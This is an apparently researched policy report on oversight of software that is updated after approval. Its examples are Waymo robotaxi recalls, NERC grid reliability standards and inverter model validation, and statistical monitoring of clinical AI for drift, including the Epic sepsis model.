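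The new strategy regulates software updates more lightly. NHTSA is replacing its 2017 guidance for developers with a new version that will still be voluntary. Fischer expects it to cover over-the-air updates and safety management systems.

### One update under American law

Suppose the taxi company that retrained its pedestrian model operates in Texas. It can test the new version against its own criteria and send it to every car without NHTSA's permission. No general federal rule requires it to announce the release.

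The company may not knowingly disable equipment that a federal standard requires, so it can't release an update that stops the brake warning light from working. But an update that makes the cars worse at obeying a police officer's hand signals doesn't violate any federal standard, because none covers hand signals.

That update could still create a defect. Under American law, a vehicle can be defective because it poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if it meets every standard. NHTSA's recall form has spaces for the numbers of any standards the product violates, and these spaces are blank in the filings for the Waymo recalls described below.

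If one of the cars crashes, the company may have to tell NHTSA under the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. Before that, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, often from the news. Between mid-June and December 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. NHTSA's follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. In 2025 the agency cut back the order, dropping types of crash that had rarely led to action, and it plans to turn what remains into a permanent regulation.

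The order covers crashes, so it doesn't require companies to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA may instead open an investigation after a police report or a video. If it finds a defect, it can order a recall, though companies usually agree to one first. A company with a fleet like Waymo's can carry out a recall with another over-the-air update, without a trip to the dealer.

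### Three Waymo recalls

#### School buses

A software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault. Waymo's software had long contained features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Together with the older features, this made the software treat stopped Waymo cars as being in the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, covers 3,067 vehicles.

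The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September. The first known incident was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same month. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction. Cars began receiving it on 5 November, and all of them had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known incident. Waymo did not decide to call this a recall until 2 December, after every car had been corrected. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

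The lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school hours. Waymo refused because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

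The district told Education Week (2026) that violations continued after the recall, and it had documented 23 by late January. In one of them, on 12 January, the car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported a further incident on 25 March.

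Waymo had corrected the fault it described, but the remote worker made a different mistake with the same result. The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX wanted changes judged by their effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. Applied to a robotaxi, that standard would cover the remote staff, who are part of its crew.

#### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down but kept going. Waymo restricted driving that day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles and describes the restriction as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development.

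The other recall took longer and shows that a restriction can end too soon. Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had dealt with the causes. The software either hadn't recognised the zones or had prioritised avoiding other hazards.

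According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), new software reached all driverless vehicles between 16 and 29 June, up to 79 days after the first incident. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

| Recall | Vehicles | First incident | First restriction on driving | Software correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None | 5–17 November 2025 |
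| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | After a review began on 20 April 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 |

A restriction can protect people within hours because nobody has to understand the fault first. The company loses business as a result, and it normally decides whether to accept that loss.

### Did anyone else test the fixes?

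Waymo does not mention a test by anyone outside the company in any of the three filings. In the school-bus filing, it refers to "successful validation" before the update went out but does not describe it. The closest thing to an independent test came from the cameras on Austin's school buses, and it involved real children. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

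Independent testing would be much easier for a recall than for driving in general, because the situation to test is already known. Choosing situations is the hardest part of a behaviour standard. An outside laboratory could stage a stopped school bus with traffic around it, vary the details and check whether the car remains stopped. The test would have to include the remote staff to catch the mistake of 12 January. Each recall would also give NHTSA a tested scenario for its future standard, and the agency could ask developers to repeat the test after every release.

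### California's permits

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars on public roads, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The state can therefore stop a service without proving a defect under federal law.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Two weeks later Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for leaving the dragging out of crash reports required by the Standing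 General Order. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless operation, so the change was never tested in driverless service.

In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The agency said three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. It called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Within days Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, and was still developing a remedy. The recalls came less than five months after its earlier construction-zone correction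 had reached the whole fleet. The new failures may have a different cause, but a regulator has good reason to ask for more than the company's own validation this time.

California's order does not protect people in Phoenix or Austin, though, and a permit is not a test of each software release. A federal behaviour standard might also narrow the state's role, because federal law bars a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork. If that standard is weak or late, the states' permits will matter more, so Congress should be careful about removing them before the standard is in place.

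### Fast correction and early harm

Waymo corrected 3,067 cars in 12 days. Owners of ordinary cars have to visit a dealer for many repairs, and many never do. A rule that made Waymo wait for approval could have delayed the correction, leaving more cars to pass stopped school buses in the meantime.

But the faulty release spread through the fleet in the same way, in about four weeks. Releasing each update to a few cars first would help catch common faults but would be much less effective for rare ones. The fleet received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. At that rate, a trial with 100 cars over the same seven weeks would have produced about 0.4 citations, with roughly a two-in-three chance of producing none.

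Recall works best when a fault first appears in near misses, as the school-bus fault did, because the company then has time to correct it before anyone is hurt. This depends on someone counting the near misses. The Standing General Order doesn't require that, and the Austin cameras that recorded the school-bus violations were installed to catch human drivers. Extending the order to serious traffic violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road, would give NHTSA the same warning everywhere.

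A recall would not have helped the woman who ended up under a car in San Francisco. That situation is rare, so there may be no series of near misses to reveal the fault before someone is injured. The only protection against such faults is testing before release, which American law leaves to the manufacturer.

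## Regulating the operator's results: electric grid reliability standards

A company that runs part of the North American grid can retrain its demand-forecasting model and rely on it the next day without asking a regulator. American robotaxi companies have much the same freedom with their software, but a grid company must also meet numerical targets for keeping the grid balanced, whatever software it uses.

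These duties became compulsory after a software failure contributed to a blackout. On 14 August 2003 the alarm program in an Ohio utility's control room failed, and the operators didn't notice for more than an hour. They missed the loss of several power lines, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Reliability standards were voluntary at the time. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) appoint an organisation to write and enforce compulsory standards.

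FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that also works with Canadian authorities. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that NERC drafts the standards, FERC reviews and approves them, and either can enforce them. Six regional bodies help NERC check that companies comply.

NERC requires the people who make real-time decisions in the main control rooms to be certified, which means passing its examination and keeping their qualification up to date. The forecasting and control software they use needs no equivalent approval.

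### Results, risks and competencies

Since 2010 NERC has tried to write standards that specify what a company must achieve and leave the method open where possible. NERC's *Results Based Standards* describes three types of requirement. A performance requirement sets an outcome, such as keeping supply and demand in balance within a limit. A risk requirement calls for a preventive step that reduces a particular risk to a tolerable level, such as maintaining the equipment that disconnects faulty lines. A competency requirement specifies a capability the company must have, such as qualified operators.

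Performance requirements are the easiest to check. According to *Clarifying Compliance* by MRO, the regional body for much of the central United States and Canada, their effects are direct and observable, and a regulator can measure them with power system data. A risk requirement can be much more prescriptive, for example by specifying how often a company must test a part.

NERC needs all three types of requirement because the most obvious performance rule, "don't cause a blackout", would be nearly useless. NERC points out that such a rule makes a company answerable only after the harm. Its *Results-Based Reliability Standard Development Guidance* therefore tells drafters to combine the types so that each requirement helps to prevent a failure. A performance rule works best when it targets something that often goes slightly wrong, long before anyone loses power.

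### Scoring one minute of balancing

On an electric grid, the regulated result is frequency. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If customers use more power than generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If customers use less, it rises. The frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so one company's mistake affects its neighbours.

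A balancing authority is the company responsible for matching supply and demand in one area. NERC's register listed 97 of them in December 2025. Each authority continuously calculates its area control error (ACE), the difference between the power it is exchanging with its neighbours and the power it should be exchanging. The power it should be exchanging includes the help it must give when the frequency is off target, and the frequency bias setting, *B*, determines how much help that is. By convention *B* is negative and in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, so −10*B* is positive and in megawatts per hertz.

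NERC's *Standard BAL-001-2* combines ACE and frequency in a score called Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1). For a single minute, the formula is

CPS1 = (2 − CF) × 100%, where CF = [ACE / (−10*B*)] × Δ*F* / ε².

Δ*F* is the actual frequency minus the scheduled frequency, and ε is a target for the size of that difference. ε is 0.018 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains.

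Take an area there with a −10*B* of 10,000 MW/Hz, at a moment when the frequency is 59.98 Hz, or 0.02 Hz low. The area should be sending its neighbours 200 MW more than scheduled, because 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. It sends only 100 MW more, so its ACE is −100 MW. The score follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the error by the bias term gives −100 / 10,000 = −0.01 Hz.
2. Multiplying by the frequency deviation gives −0.01 × −0.02 = 0.0002.
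3. Dividing by 0.018², which is 0.000324, gives a CF of about 0.617.
4. CPS1 is therefore (2 − 0.617) × 100%, or about 138%.

The two minus signs cancel, so CF is positive and the score falls below 200%. The operator loses points for being short of power when the whole grid was short. If the frequency had been 0.02 Hz high, the same ACE of −100 MW would have helped to bring it down, and the minute would have scored about 262%.

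The formula also penalises an error more heavily when other areas make it too. If many areas were short at once and the frequency fell by 0.06 Hz, an ACE of −100 MW would score only 15%. This matters for software because several companies may buy forecasts from the same supplier and be wrong on the same evening.

A company complies if its score over the preceding 12 calendar months is at least 100%, even if some minutes score lower, and it has to check this every month. The standard averages the minute-by-minute products before dividing by ε², which gives the same result as averaging the minutes' scores. The target ε differs between grids. In Texas it is 0.030 Hz, and the minute in the example would score 178% against it.

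#### A limit on long errors

A yearly average can stay high even if performance is poor for part of the year. Suppose a retrained forecasting model underestimates demand on summer evenings and leaves the area 600 MW short for two hours a day throughout July and August, while the frequency is again 0.02 Hz low. Each of those minutes scores about −170%. If the area scores 150% for the rest of the year, its average is still about 145%.

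A second requirement in BAL-001-2 therefore limits how long a large error can last. A company's ACE may not exceed a limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes, and the limit tightens as the frequency moves away from 60 Hz. For the example area, the limit is a shortfall of 1,458 MW when the frequency is 0.02 Hz low and 540 MW when it is 0.054 Hz low.

The area with the bad forecast would break neither requirement at 59.98 Hz. That is reasonable if the rest of the grid can absorb the shortfall, since the standard is meant to control frequency, which doesn't require a perfect forecast. The operators would probably notice within days and schedule more generation.

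### Why the score works with any software

CPS1 uses measurements of power and frequency. The calculation is the same whether the company forecasts demand with a spreadsheet or a neural network, and retraining the network doesn't change it. FERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard* (2015) approved the rule in April 2015, and a company that has replaced its forecasting model every month since then has still used the same formula.

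The electric grid is unusually well suited to regulation by results, because the results can be measured cheaply and within seconds. Cheating as Volkswagen did would also be difficult, because the grid is tested during ordinary operation and there is no separate test for the software to detect.

The company calculates its own score from its own meters. NERC requires it to keep the underlying data for the current year and the three before it, at the original sampling rate, so that auditors can repeat the calculation. If less than half of the data for a minute are valid, that minute doesn't count toward the score. If the missing data are frequency readings, the 30-minute clock also resets. A fault in the recording equipment could therefore interrupt the count toward a violation, so auditors should check whether the gaps tend to fall in minutes of poor performance.

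A grid operator's good reliability score doesn't prove that its forecasting software is good. Operators can compensate for a poor forecast by keeping more generators on standby, which customers pay for. The score covers the people, the software and the spare capacity together. That is the right thing to measure for a regulator concerned with blackouts, but a company choosing between two forecasting models still has to test the models themselves.

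### Testing relays and recording changes

Protective relays detect a short circuit and disconnect the faulty line. They may do nothing for years and then have to work within a fraction of a second, so a company can't use daily results to judge them the way it can to judge how well it balances supply and demand.

NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* lets a company follow fixed maximum maintenance intervals, set its own intervals from measured failure rates, or combine the two. Under the fixed schedule, it must test an ordinary relay at least every six years, and a digital relay that monitors itself at least every twelve.

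To set its own interval, the company must group at least 60 similar components and keep to the fixed schedule until it has results for at least 30. It can then use any interval at which no more than 4% of the components it tests have failed. If failures later reach 4%, it has three years to bring them back down. Batteries must always stay on the fixed schedule, according to *NERC PRC-005 Protection System Maintenance Programs* by Oxmaint, which sells maintenance software.

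This is a good way to let a firm replace a prescriptive rule with evidence, though the minimum sample is small. With 30 tests, the 4% limit allows one failure. A group of relays with a true failure rate of 10% would meet that limit about 18% of the time.

Software is a more basic problem for this method. NERC's *PRC-005-5*, the previous version of the standard, excludes failures caused by software errors, design errors or wrong settings from the 4%. That makes sense for a maintenance schedule, because testing a relay more often won't correct a programming mistake that every copy shares. A separate NERC standard requires companies to investigate relays that operate wrongly. But a regulator couldn't copy the 4% rule for a learning system and expect it to detect a bad update.

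CIP-010, one of NERC's cybersecurity standards, deals directly with software changes. NERC's draft *CIP-010-4* (2018) states that its purpose is to prevent and detect unauthorised changes that could lead to faulty operation. The company records a baseline for each important computer system, including its custom software, open network ports and security patches, and must authorise and document any departure from it. *Vulnerability and Configuration Management*, from Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, says the company must check the most critical systems for changes at least every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised ones.

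These are mostly prescriptive rules about records, and like other such rules, they can be met without good results. A company could install a worse forecasting model and still comply fully, as long as the required person had signed the form.

The rule also may not cover every retrained model. New weights in an unchanged program might count as a change to custom software or only as new data. CIP-010 applies to systems whose failure could affect the grid within about 15 minutes, so it may not cover a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand.

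*Why do we need to replace NERC CIP-010 R1?*, a post on the industry site Energy Central, argues that documenting compliance with the standard costs a great deal and adds little security, and that NERC should set objectives instead. Revising a prescriptive rule is also slow. The work that led to the next version began in March 2016, and the final draft, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, is dated 2024.

### Solar plants that didn't match their models

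Grid planners rely partly on a computer model when they decide whether to let a large power plant connect. The plant's owner supplies the model, and the planners use it to simulate short circuits and other disturbances to see whether the plant would stay connected. If the real plant behaves differently from the model, the planners have based their approval on inaccurate results.

This is a particular problem for solar plants because software determines how they respond. Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current the grid uses. A conventional generator's heavy spinning mass keeps it turning through a brief disturbance, but an inverter's response depends on its program and settings, and an engineer can change either after the planners have finished their study.

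In August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire caused a short circuit on a transmission line in southern California. The line's protection worked normally, but solar plants cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW. TRC (2023), an engineering consultancy, describes two causes. Many inverters shut down because they had miscalculated the frequency. Others went into "momentary cessation", a mode the investigators hadn't known about, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is abnormal.

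NERC's investigators attributed about 700 MW of the loss to the frequency error. A short circuit briefly distorts the voltage wave, and the inverters calculated the frequency from the distorted part. They registered a severe drop when the real frequency had hardly changed.

Similar failures continued until at least May 2018, and NERC responded by revising its standard on protection settings, effective October 2022, according to TRC's *NERC's Revised PRC-024-3 Standard for Inverter-Based Generation Effective in October 2022* (2022). Before the revision took effect, two more large failures occurred near Odessa in west Texas. In May 2021 a fault at a gas-fired plant led solar plants up to 200 miles away to cut their output by 1,112 MW. In June 2022 another fault caused the loss of 1,711 MW of solar power and 844 MW of conventional generation. The total of 2,555 MW was close to the sudden loss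 of 2,750 MW that the Texas grid must be able to withstand.

NERC's reports on Odessa found that the inverters shut down for many reasons, and that the models used in planning studies couldn't reproduce most of them. Some of the plants involved in 2021 failed again in 2022.

None of these inverters was learning, and in some cases the model had probably been wrong from the start, so this isn't a pure example of change after approval. But for a regulator the result is the same as when a developer retrains a medical device and keeps the old test report. Inverters of the same make can also fail together, as copies of a bad software release do.

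### Checking the models against the plants

FERC responded in October 2023 by directing NERC, in Order No. 901, to write standards for inverter-based plants in four areas: sharing data, validating models, studying the grid with those models, and performance during disturbances.

The older standard, PRC-024, restricted certain protection settings, but a plant with permitted settings could still disconnect or stop operating for some other reason. The new standard, PRC-029-1, corrects this by regulating performance. It requires the plant to "ride through" a disturbance, which means staying connected and operating while voltage and frequency remain within set limits.

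Complying takes more than changing a setting, and some owners will not be ready by the compliance dates, which are 1 October 2026 for larger plants and 1 January 2027 for smaller ones. Mali (2026) told companies on the mid-Atlantic grid in *Reliability Compliance Update* that there is a shortage of qualified manufacturers and suppliers to do the design work. NERC has therefore told its enforcement staff how to use discretion towards owners who miss the dates for that work.

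FERC approved the model standards in February 2026. They distinguish verification from validation. Verification means confirming from the plant's documents that the model has the right structure and settings. Validation means comparing the model's predictions with measurements of what the plant did. If an inverter's software contains an unknown error, its model could pass verification and fail validation.

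One of the new standards, MOD-026-2, requires owners to give planners models that represent the equipment in service and to inform them of changes to those models. Under another, MOD-033-3, planners must compare their model of the whole system with the system's actual behaviour, including during a real disturbance, at least once every 24 months. Order No. 901 also requires recording equipment at the plants, which should supply the measurements.

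If an inverter manufacturer sends out new firmware that makes its products less likely to shut down unnecessarily, no federal official has to approve it. The plant's owner must keep its model of the plant consistent with the plant as it now is. This is a sensible way to handle software that changes often, but two years is a long time between comparisons of the model with the plant's actual behavior. A manufacturer could release several versions in that time, and a comparison reveals little about a setting that no disturbance has triggered.

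#### When the manufacturer no longer supports the model

The main dispute before FERC was about old plants. Ordinary planning models represent the voltage as a smooth wave, so they can't show an inverter miscalculating the frequency from a distorted wave. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models can, because they calculate the wave itself in very small time steps. MOD-026-2 requires owners of inverter-based plants to provide EMT models, but exempts a "legacy" plant if the original manufacturer no longer supports such a model. A plant is "legacy" if it starts commercial operation before the standard takes effect.

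Six regional grid operators, including those for Texas, New York and New England, objected that the exemption shifts the work to planners, who know less about the plants, and weakens manufacturers' incentive to support their models for a plant's whole life. NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to deliberately stress the plant to learn how it behaves, which could endanger the grid. It added that planners could use generic models and that the number of exempt plants should shrink.

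FERC sided with NERC, though owners must document that the manufacturer has stopped supporting the model. NERC's point about stress tests is strong, but generic models seem a poor substitute because the failures in California and Texas came from quirks of particular products. Regulators of any long-lived product that contains software will face the same difficulty when a supplier closes or loses interest, so they should require continued support before the first sale.

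Mali reports that in August 2026 NERC's standards committee discontinued a group of lower-priority drafting projects, including several on models of inverter-based plants. The committee intends to reconsider them under a new procedure. The decision doesn't repeal the standards that FERC has approved.

NERC is applying the same approach to data centres, which can also disconnect in large numbers. In July 2024 a fault in Virginia led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand at once, which pushes frequency up instead of down. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) lists the task force, incident review and alert that followed. A draft standard open for comment until 18 September 2026 covers studies before connection, modelling data and "qualified changes", meaning later changes important enough to need another review by planners.

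### AI in the control room

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. White papers are not binding, and NERC doesn't seem to have followed this one with a standard. The new drafts in Mali's September 2026 update cover data centres as users of electricity, not AI tools for operators.

Other organisations have published advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations and better forecasts. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) wrote Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Framework Workbook* for grid companies considering AI. They begin by warning that 95% of organisations across all sectors report little or no measurable return from AI. Texas RE (2026) gave companies a talk in March on uses of AI in grid operations and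 how to reduce the risks.

The standards already cover much of this. If an operator accepts a bad recommendation and the area runs short of power, the company's score worsens just as it would after a human mistake, and the company can't blame its supplier. The company therefore has a reason to test the tool well.

Standards that measure the operator's results work less well for a tool that acts by itself within seconds, because a fast error can do its damage long before 30 minutes have passed. They also do not test advice that matters only in an emergency. A program that recommends how to restore power after a blackout might go unused for ten years and have no effect on CPS1 in that time. NERC could require regular tests of such a program, as it does for relays. For a program that acts automatically, it could add a fixed limit on how much power the program may move before a person confirms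 the action.

### Constant frequency, rare blackouts

CPS1 is hard to copy because few industries have an immediate measure of results like grid frequency. A hospital cannot tell right away how many bleeds its brain-scan program missed, because someone has to find out later what was wrong with each patient, and for some patients that never happens. The grid company also chooses the software, uses it and answers for the result. In medicine, a developer and many hospitals share those roles, so regulators who held only the hospital responsible might punish it for an update it could not check.

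Even on the grid, a good everyday frequency score is weak evidence about the risk of a major blackout. The joint American and Canadian investigation of the 2003 blackout ruled out unusual frequency beforehand as a cause. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 involved excessive voltage, which a frequency score doesn't measure.

The Odessa failure of 2022 shows how little a single emergency affects CPS1. Texas has only one balancing authority, so its error consists only of the frequency-correction term, and CF reduces to Δ*F*²/ε². The frequency fell to about 59.7 Hz. A full minute at that level would score −9,800%, but it would lower the 12-month average by about 0.02 percentage points because a year has 525,600 minutes. For this kind of danger, NERC's separate standards for recovery from sudden losses matter far more than the average.

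Regulators can't judge new software by counting large blackouts. The eastern grid has had two on the scale of the 2003 blackout since the 1960s, and as with fatal crashes, that is far too few to show whether the software has made another more likely.

NERC's 2026 *State of Reliability* report found measurable improvements but a shrinking margin for error, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). In March 2026, NERC's chief executive told Congress much the same in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026) and called January's Winter Storm Fern a near miss. Grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies between 24 January and 3 February, two of them at the highest level, but never had to cut off customers to keep the main grid stable. Robb warned that a larger, longer or colder storm could have ended very differently.

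## Monitoring approved software and acting when it gets worse

To monitor its brain-scan program, a hospital has to choose a measure of performance, find out each patient's actual diagnosis, decide how bad the results must get before someone acts, and look for the cause of any decline. The hospital or the manufacturer can then restrict the program's use, go back to an earlier version, or recall the program. A change control plan may describe these steps, but someone still has to collect the diagnoses.

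### Choosing a measure and an alarm line

The obvious measure to track is the one the approval was based on, which for this program is sensitivity. The hospital should also track false alarms, because a program could reach perfect sensitivity by flagging every scan.

Suppose sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.85. With 100 confirmed bleeds, the standard error at 0.90 is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.03, so the fall is less than two standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 400 bleeds, the standard error is 0.015, and the fall is more than three standard errors.

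If the hospital investigates whenever the score is more than two standard errors below 0.90, an unchanged program will trigger a false alarm about 2% of the time at either sample size. The worse program will trigger the alarm about a third of the time with 100 bleeds and about 85% of the time with 400. A small hospital that scans 250 heads a month and finds a bleed in one patient in ten needs four months to collect 100 bleeds and sixteen months to collect 400.

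#### Control charts

The hospital can check results as they arrive instead of waiting for a full batch. Factories have done this since the 1920s with control charts, which plot results against a line that triggers an investigation when crossed. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is a good choice for detecting small, lasting declines because it adds up weak evidence.

For this program, the hospital could keep a running total, adding seven points for every missed bleed and subtracting one for every bleed found, without letting it go below zero. The weights reflect how the likelihood of each result changes between the two sensitivities. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 0.85 as at 0.90, while a find is only about 6% less likely, and on a logarithmic scale the change for a miss is about seven times as large. The total tends to fall back to zero at a sensitivity of 0.90 and to climb at 0.85.

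The hospital then has to choose the total at which it will investigate. These are averages for the small hospital, with 25 bleeds a month:

| Alarm line | Time between false alarms | Time to notice a fall to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 130 bleeds, or 5 months | 48 bleeds, or 2 months |
| 35 points | 540 bleeds, or nearly 2 years | 108 bleeds, or 4 months |
| 55 points | 2,360 bleeds, or 8 years | 200 bleeds, or 8 months |

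A low line wastes staff time, while a high line leaves patients exposed for longer. Choosing between them isn't purely a statistical decision, because it depends on how much harm a miss does and how much staff time an investigation takes. Large failures are much easier to catch. If sensitivity fell to 0.50, the chart with a 35-point line would usually raise an alarm after about a dozen bleeds.

Pooling data from forty hospitals of this size, which together see 1,000 bleeds a month, also cuts the time needed to collect 200 bleeds from eight months to six days. But if sensitivity falls by 0.05 at only one of them, perhaps because it bought a new scanner, the pooled sensitivity falls by about 0.001. The manufacturer needs the pooled chart, but each hospital also needs its own to detect local problems.

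### When the recorded outcomes mislead

The example so far assumes that the hospital knows which patients had a bleed. Suppose 100 patients have one and the program flags 85 of them. Doctors check every flagged scan, but discover only 5 of the 15 bleeds the program missed. The records now show 90 bleeds, of which the program found 85, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%. The hospital could correct for this by having a specialist reread a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the program's answer. That is expensive because only about one unflagged scan in a hundred would contain a bleed, so the specialist would have to read many of them.

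Some diagnoses are made late. A patient sent home with a missed bleed may come back two weeks later, or go to a different hospital and never appear in the first one's records. The most recent month therefore tends to look better than it was. Counting patients only after a fixed follow-up period fixes most of this but delays every alarm by the same period.

A change in the patients can look like a change in the software. Suppose the program finds 95% of large bleeds and 75% of small ones. If three-quarters of the bleeds are large, its overall sensitivity is 90%. If the hospital starts to scan more people after minor falls and half the bleeds are now small, sensitivity drops to 85%, although the program detects each kind of bleed as well as before. Going back to an earlier version wouldn't help. The hospital should track sensitivity separately for large and small bleeds, and it may also decide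 that a program this weak on small bleeds no longer suits its patients.

Programs that predict events are also hard to monitor because a useful alert changes what happens next. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment and the program warns about 80 of them. Doctors treat those 80 early and prevent 40 emergencies. The records then show 60 emergencies, 40 with a warning and 20 without, so the program seems to have caught 67% instead of 80%. The warnings for the 40 patients who did not deteriorate count as false alarms. If the developer retrains the program on these records, the program may learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

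Recording who received treatment and when helps an analyst correct for this. The cleanest solution is to withhold alerts from a few patients at random and compare the groups, but that is hard to defend once people believe the alerts save lives.

### A sepsis model in use

A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why hospitals should test such software on their own patients. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* that its AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own material. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged 18%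 of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

These figures don't prove that the model had declined, since it may never have worked well in Michigan. Nobody could tell which was true without a local test from the start.

The timing of predictions also affects how accurate a model appears. In 2024 Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues evaluated the same hospital's sepsis model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted predictions made up to the point where patients met the definition of sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had already recognised the problem, the model did about as well as guessing. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and a model can pick up those orders from the record. A monitoring team that ignored the timing would therefore credit the software with detecting cases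 that doctors had already recognised.

The Michigan hospital did act on one failure. In April 2020 it switched the model off because COVID-19 had changed its mix of patients and the model was producing too many spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues described in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Staff could see the extra alerts at once, but a rise in missed cases would have been much harder to notice because the model gives no alert when it misses one.

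### Detecting drift before the diagnoses arrive

Because outcomes take time to appear, a hospital can also watch the program's inputs and outputs, which it can do without waiting for diagnoses. If the brain-scan program has flagged 12% of scans for a year and flags 8% of 250 scans this month, the rate has fallen by about two standard errors. More elaborate methods compare the images themselves, or compress each one to a short list of numbers and test whether this month's lists look like last year's.

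A drawback of monitoring inputs is that they can change without doing any harm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays. The detectors picked up the arrival of COVID-19, although the accuracy of the model that read the X-rays hardly changed. How well they worked depended heavily on the number of images and the kind of patient. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the right answers for the same images change, and a detector that checks only images will miss it.

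In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri and colleagues used drift alarms to decide when to retrain models that predicted the risk of death. They studied 143,049 inpatients at seven hospitals in Toronto. This approach improved predictions during the pandemic, but they tested it only on past records.

Input monitoring works best as an early warning that helps a hospital decide where to look. A change in the inputs can justify a quick review of 50 recent scans, but it is weak evidence for withdrawing a program that may still be working well.

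### From an alarm to a recall

After an alarm, the hospital should first check the data, because a change in how clerks record diagnoses can trigger an alarm as easily as a bad model can. It can then rerun the installed program on a stored set of scans with known diagnoses. If a locked program gives exactly the same answers as before, the software is the same and something around it has changed, such as the patients or the scanners. If the answers differ, someone has changed the software, perhaps without telling the hospital.

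Restricting use is the fastest response, and it doesn't require knowing the cause. The hospital might stop using the program on one type of scanner or require a second doctor to read every scan. Rolling back to the previous version makes sense if the trouble began with an update and the older version still works well on current patients. If other hospitals have the same fault, the manufacturer should correct or withdraw the product everywhere. Under American law, either action is a recall. A manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has ten working days to report the correction to the FDA.

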